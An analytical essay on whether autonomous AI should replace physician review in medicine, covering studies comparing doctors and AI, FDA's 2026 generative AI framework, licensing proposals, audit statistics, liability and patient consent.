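In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in JAMA in August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors predict that AI alone will soon do better than doctors, with or without AI, at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They argue that doctors assigned to correct the AI's errors are likely to make its performance worse.

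Part of their evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that working with AI improved results when the humans had been better than the AI, but when the AI had been better, the two together did worse than the AI alone. That is consistent with how review works, since a doctor checking an accurate program has few errors to catch and many correct answers to overrule.

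epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports one of the starkest comparisons, in which GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92% for diagnostic reasoning and physicians using it scored 76%. Gottlieb seems to have had the same experiment in mind when he partly blamed a separate portal for physicians' failure to benefit. In a randomised trial, Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 physicians to decide how to manage five written cases. McDuff and colleagues (2025) gave 302 difficult published cases to 20 internists and counted how often the correct diagnosis was among the first ten suggestions.

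| Task | Doctors without the AI | Doctors with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning in written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Managing five written cases (Goh and colleagues) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosing 302 difficult cases (McDuff and colleagues) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

Adding a doctor reduced accuracy by anywhere from less than one to 16 percentage points. In Goh and colleagues' trial, physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so keeping the doctor for other reasons would apparently reduce accuracy very little.

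The AI in these experiments also had some human help, because someone had already questioned and examined the patients, decided which findings mattered and written them down. Google's AMIE system did its own questioning in 159 simulated consultations, and assessors rated its history-taking favourably 85% of the time, compared with 50% for physicians. But simulated patients may answer more clearly than sick people do. Microsoft's diagnostic system solved difficult cases about four times as often as physicians in a comparison using 56 cases, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

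There are fewer studies of real patients. In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a study of virtual urgent care that covered mainly simple respiratory and urinary complaints. The AI gave no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low, and the physicians who judged the answers were not blinded. The abstentions may be a strength, because a program that reliably identifies hard cases could refer those to a doctor, who would not have to review the thousands of others where she has little to add.

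Most of these studies measured the quality of decisions, not patient outcomes. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, warns that better scores on a medical process don't necessarily mean better care, and cites the Nairobi trial, in which AI improved documentation without reducing treatment failure. Emanuel and his co-authors could answer that clinicians there fully followed only a fifth of the advice that came with red alerts. The trial can't settle this, because no group received care from the AI alone.

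The models in these studies are out of date. Emanuel and his co-authors dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. epocrates points out that newer models have also replaced the ones that produced the favourable results. This helps Emanuel's case more than it hurts it, since a newer model will probably do at least as well on tasks an older one already mastered, but it doesn't show how either would do with a frightened patient who leaves out important details.

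Both sides have something to gain. Neal Khosla, who co-wrote the JAMA article, runs the AI clinic company Curai Health, and his co-author Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The American Medical Association (AMA) represents the doctors whose role is in question. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop" and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an AI to treat them in an emergency room. Yet the JAMA article is about cognitive tasks and accepts that physical procedures still need humans. It also makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists and the two work best together.

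### Software that already acts alone

FDA can already authorise a device that needs no reviewer. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and shows a primary care office whether to refer the patient, without a clinician interpreting the images. In a study of 900 patients, it detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and gave a correct negative result for about 90% of those without it. FDA could assess the program on those figures. But IDx-DR looks for one disease in one kind of image, so it is much easier to test than software that might have to choose among dozens of antibiotics.

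Utah went further in January 2026, when it began a trial in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. Press reports at the launch said that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the chatbot could renew that class without a physician's approval. This requirement for physician review is therefore temporary if the software does well. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts that renewing a stable prescription is less risky than making a diagnosis, but questions whether existing law allows a machine to prescribe independently.

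STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) describes "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which a human takes over complex cases and monitors the rest. It compares the human to a school principal who doesn't know about a problem until a student turns up at the office. If a program wrongly classifies a case as routine, it may never send the case to anyone.

With UpDoc, an app that helps people with diabetes adjust their insulin, the doctor reviews a dosing rule once instead of approving every dose. According to FDA's decision summary, the health care provider sets an individual treatment plan, including the instructions for changing the dose, and the patient then talks to the software, which helps them follow the plan. The law firm Steptoe explains that a fixed algorithm handles the dosing and a language model handles the conversation. The doctor could still rubber-stamp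 the plan, and an error in it would affect every later dose, but she has far fewer decisions to think about.

Sources conflict over what FDA cleared when it cleared UpDoc as a Class II device on 23 December 2025, in the product category for drug dose calculators (FDA, 2025). In June 2026 the company announced that it had the first FDA-cleared clinical AI platform of its kind, using patient-facing large language models (Innolitics, *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, 2026). *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, from the law firm McGuireWoods, also treats it as the first such clearance. But a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services later told MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI-enabled device.

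Both statements may be true in a narrow sense. FDA may regard UpDoc as a dose calculator with a conversational interface, while the company may be describing the whole product. Either way, the clearance is weak evidence that FDA is ready to let a language model choose treatment, because a fixed algorithm sets the dose within a doctor's plan.

### How FDA might grade independence

FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026 concerns generative AI devices, but its framework could suit other software. The framework ranks a software function by how independently it acts and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The scale for independence runs from non-directive information, such as a cardiovascular risk score, to information that directs an action, then to action under a health care professional's supervision, and finally to fully autonomous action.

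In FDA examples reported in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, but telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection is lower risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The consequences of an error therefore matter however independently the software acts.

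FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive, and a conversation that begins with general information could become more directive. This is stricter than accepting a disclaimer, but FDA would still judge the product and not what the user does with it.

The word "supervision" is harder to interpret. A supervising doctor might approve each action, watch a list of actions and stop the bad ones, or be on call. FDA would also have to decide whether it is enough for the maker to intend supervision. Neither Innolitics nor *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports a definition that settles these questions.

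A product's position on the grid would help determine the evidence required, so FDA needs to place it there before sale and would presumably have to start from intended supervision. A version of the antibiotic program that prepares each prescription for a doctor to approve would count as supervised in both clinics, though in clinic B it might be autonomous in practice. FDA could treat the approval button as it proposes to treat "talk to your doctor", giving it no credit unless the maker shows that ordinary doctors catch errors before pressing it. Without that evidence, FDA would test the program as if it acted alone.

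### An examination for software

FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach, inspired by how clinicians qualify without being examined on every possible patient. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's reasoning that generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing to be practical.

The first stage would be benchmarking, which means running many test cases through the finished product. Innolitics lists ten proposed elements, including whether the software recognises emergencies, calculates doses correctly, indicates uncertainty and gives consistent answers when someone rephrases a question. Software that sent everybody to the emergency department would also fail. For software that carries out several steps by itself, FDA would look for human checkpoints before irreversible actions,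 so it isn't proposing to remove people entirely.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take several forms:

- running the software on records of real patients;
- "shadow deployment", in which it works alongside ordinary care but nobody sees its output;
- consultations with actors playing patients;
- having clinicians judge its output on real cases;
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

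Shadow deployment suits the third position particularly well. It measures the software's own errors on current patients, before a doctor can correct them or be misled by them. It can't show what patients would do with the advice, such as misunderstanding or ignoring an instruction.

Where there is no single correct answer, FDA suggests comparing the software with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The choice could decide whether a product passes, because software that falls short of an expert panel might still be better than the doctor a patient would actually see.

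FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks periodically or have independent clinicians review samples of real output. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory services, likes this because premarket studies can bankrupt a company and test only one version of the software. Lenz is more sceptical, noting that FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but been reluctant to make it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the focus on monitoring. She thinks vendors should be responsible for keeping their products working, but in her experience they don't always do so.

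Others would take the comparison with clinicians further and license the software. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) discusses licensing in connection with a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe without human sign-off. In a 2026 JAMA article, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a licensing framework for what they call autonomous clinical AI. They describe agents that decide on care "without per-case clinician review" (quoted in Hodges, 2026, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*). Emanuel and Wachter both support licensing but disagree about how good the software will be. Emanuel's later JAMA article criticises Wachter's view that AI-aided physicians will provide the best care.

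The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would license software according to whether its role is informational or autonomous and how risky the patient's condition is, much like FDA's two scales. It would also include a legislative finding that regulation must not protect the economic interests of human incumbents, which the AMA may oppose.

Exams work for clinicians partly because someone who can manage ten illnesses can usually manage a slightly different eleventh. Software may pass an exam and then fail when a user lists the same symptoms in a different order. It may also have been trained on the exam questions, a problem that FDA acknowledges for public benchmarks. Lenz wonders whether the terms "benchmarking" and "clinical confirmation" add anything, since they essentially describe the verification and validation that device makers already do.

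### The reviewer comes back in

FDA's framework still gives weight to the user's ability to check an output, which is why the paper includes questions about patients and generalists. The law firm Arnold & Porter reports that FDA describes this consideration as apparently consistent with the independent-review criterion for clinical decision support. Having a specialist as the user could therefore lower a product's assessed risk, even if the specialist never checks the output.

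A bigger obstacle is that the paper is about devices. Covington quotes FDA as saying that "some or all" of the generative functions now spreading through health care may lie outside the focus of its device oversight. Software that meets all four statutory criteria is not a device, so it would never have to take the examination. Its maker could avoid a test of how well the program works alone by intending a doctor to check it, and regulation would still rely on the reviewer.

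The paper also does not show how positions on the grid would correspond to Classes I, II and III, or how much evidence each position would require. FDA explicitly leaves open whether it would need new legal authority. Congress would probably have to narrow the exclusion it created in 2016 before FDA could regulate all decision support by performance and harm. FDA could use final orders only for individual functions that it found dangerous.

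For now, companies have reason to stay outside the framework. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, said that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that nobody wanted to be the guinea pig.

### Rare failures

Testing software alone is least reassuring about rare, dangerous errors. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250 in Utah, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% (95% confidence limit). To show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, they would need to review about 30,000 renewals without finding a dangerous one. A computer can generate that many test cases quickly, but the dangerous errors may come from situations that nobody thought to include.

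Random audits have the same difficulty. Suppose software handles 100,000 cases and makes 20 dangerous errors. If experts examine a random 1% of the cases, they have about an 82% chance of seeing none of the 20. They would do better to examine more of the cases where an error is likely or would be serious, such as patients taking many medicines.

A doctor who reviews every case has a chance to catch all 20, though the experiments suggest she would miss many of them. She may also have information the software lacks, such as an allergy the patient mentions on the way out. And a program can repeat the same mistake at every clinic that uses it, while one doctor's mistakes mostly affect her own patients.

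### Accountability and consent

Liability law, regulation and payment generally assume that a human is supervising. epocrates notes that no reimbursement category exists for care without a clinician. McGuireWoods expects state laws on the practice of medicine to keep clinical AI in a supporting role.

Removing the reviewer might make responsibility clearer. The maker could no longer shift responsibility to a doctor who had four seconds to notice the problem, a practice that Toro-Tobon and colleagues object to. But lawmakers would have to assign the responsibility to someone. Federal law already blocks many state-law injury claims over devices that have gone through premarket approval, so a patient harmed by an authorised autonomous device could be left without compensation from either the maker or the clinic.

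Patients may also object to having no doctor involved. Someone might let software renew her blood pressure tablets but want a person to consider a cancer diagnosis. She can make that choice only if the clinic tells her who, if anyone, will review the decision, and the choice means little if she would have to wait three months to see a doctor. In the European Union, a clinic that openly removed the doctor from significant decisions would also need the patient's explicit consent or a suitable law permitting it.

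*How AI can Learn from the Law* (Cohen, Babic and Gerke, 2023) suggests using human experts only for appeals against algorithmic decisions. This would save a lot of doctors' time, and people who distrust the software could still reach a human. It suits decisions that people can recognise as bad for them, such as an insurer's refusal to pay, though Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal those. But a patient who receives the wrong antibiotic may not know there is anything to appeal.

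### The burden on simple tools

If a regulator gave no weight to human review, a program that warns of drug interactions would count as a medical device even if it showed its sources and a pharmacist checked every warning. Europe already takes roughly this approach, and the European Commission is now trying to reduce the burden. A small company might decide that a useful reference tool wasn't worth the cost of registering, testing and monitoring it.

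The regulator could exempt low-risk functions because their errors do little harm, whoever reviews them. FDA's 2019 draft guidance took a similar approach. But the regulator would have to define low risk carefully, since a misplaced decimal point in even a simple dosing calculator can cause serious harm. Shared benchmarks could make testing cheaper for the functions that aren't exempt.

The antibiotic program would probably need some testing, because antibiotics can cause severe reactions and the wrong one can leave an infection untreated. Suppose the regulator compared the program with the median doctor, who picked the wrong drug in 8% of similar cases. A program with a 5% error rate could pass if its mistakes were no more dangerous than the doctor's. Clinic B's patients would then get better prescriptions than the median doctor would give them alone, even if nobody there read the recommendations.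 If the median doctor's error rate were 3%, the program would fail, and the careful doctors in clinic A would lose access to it too.
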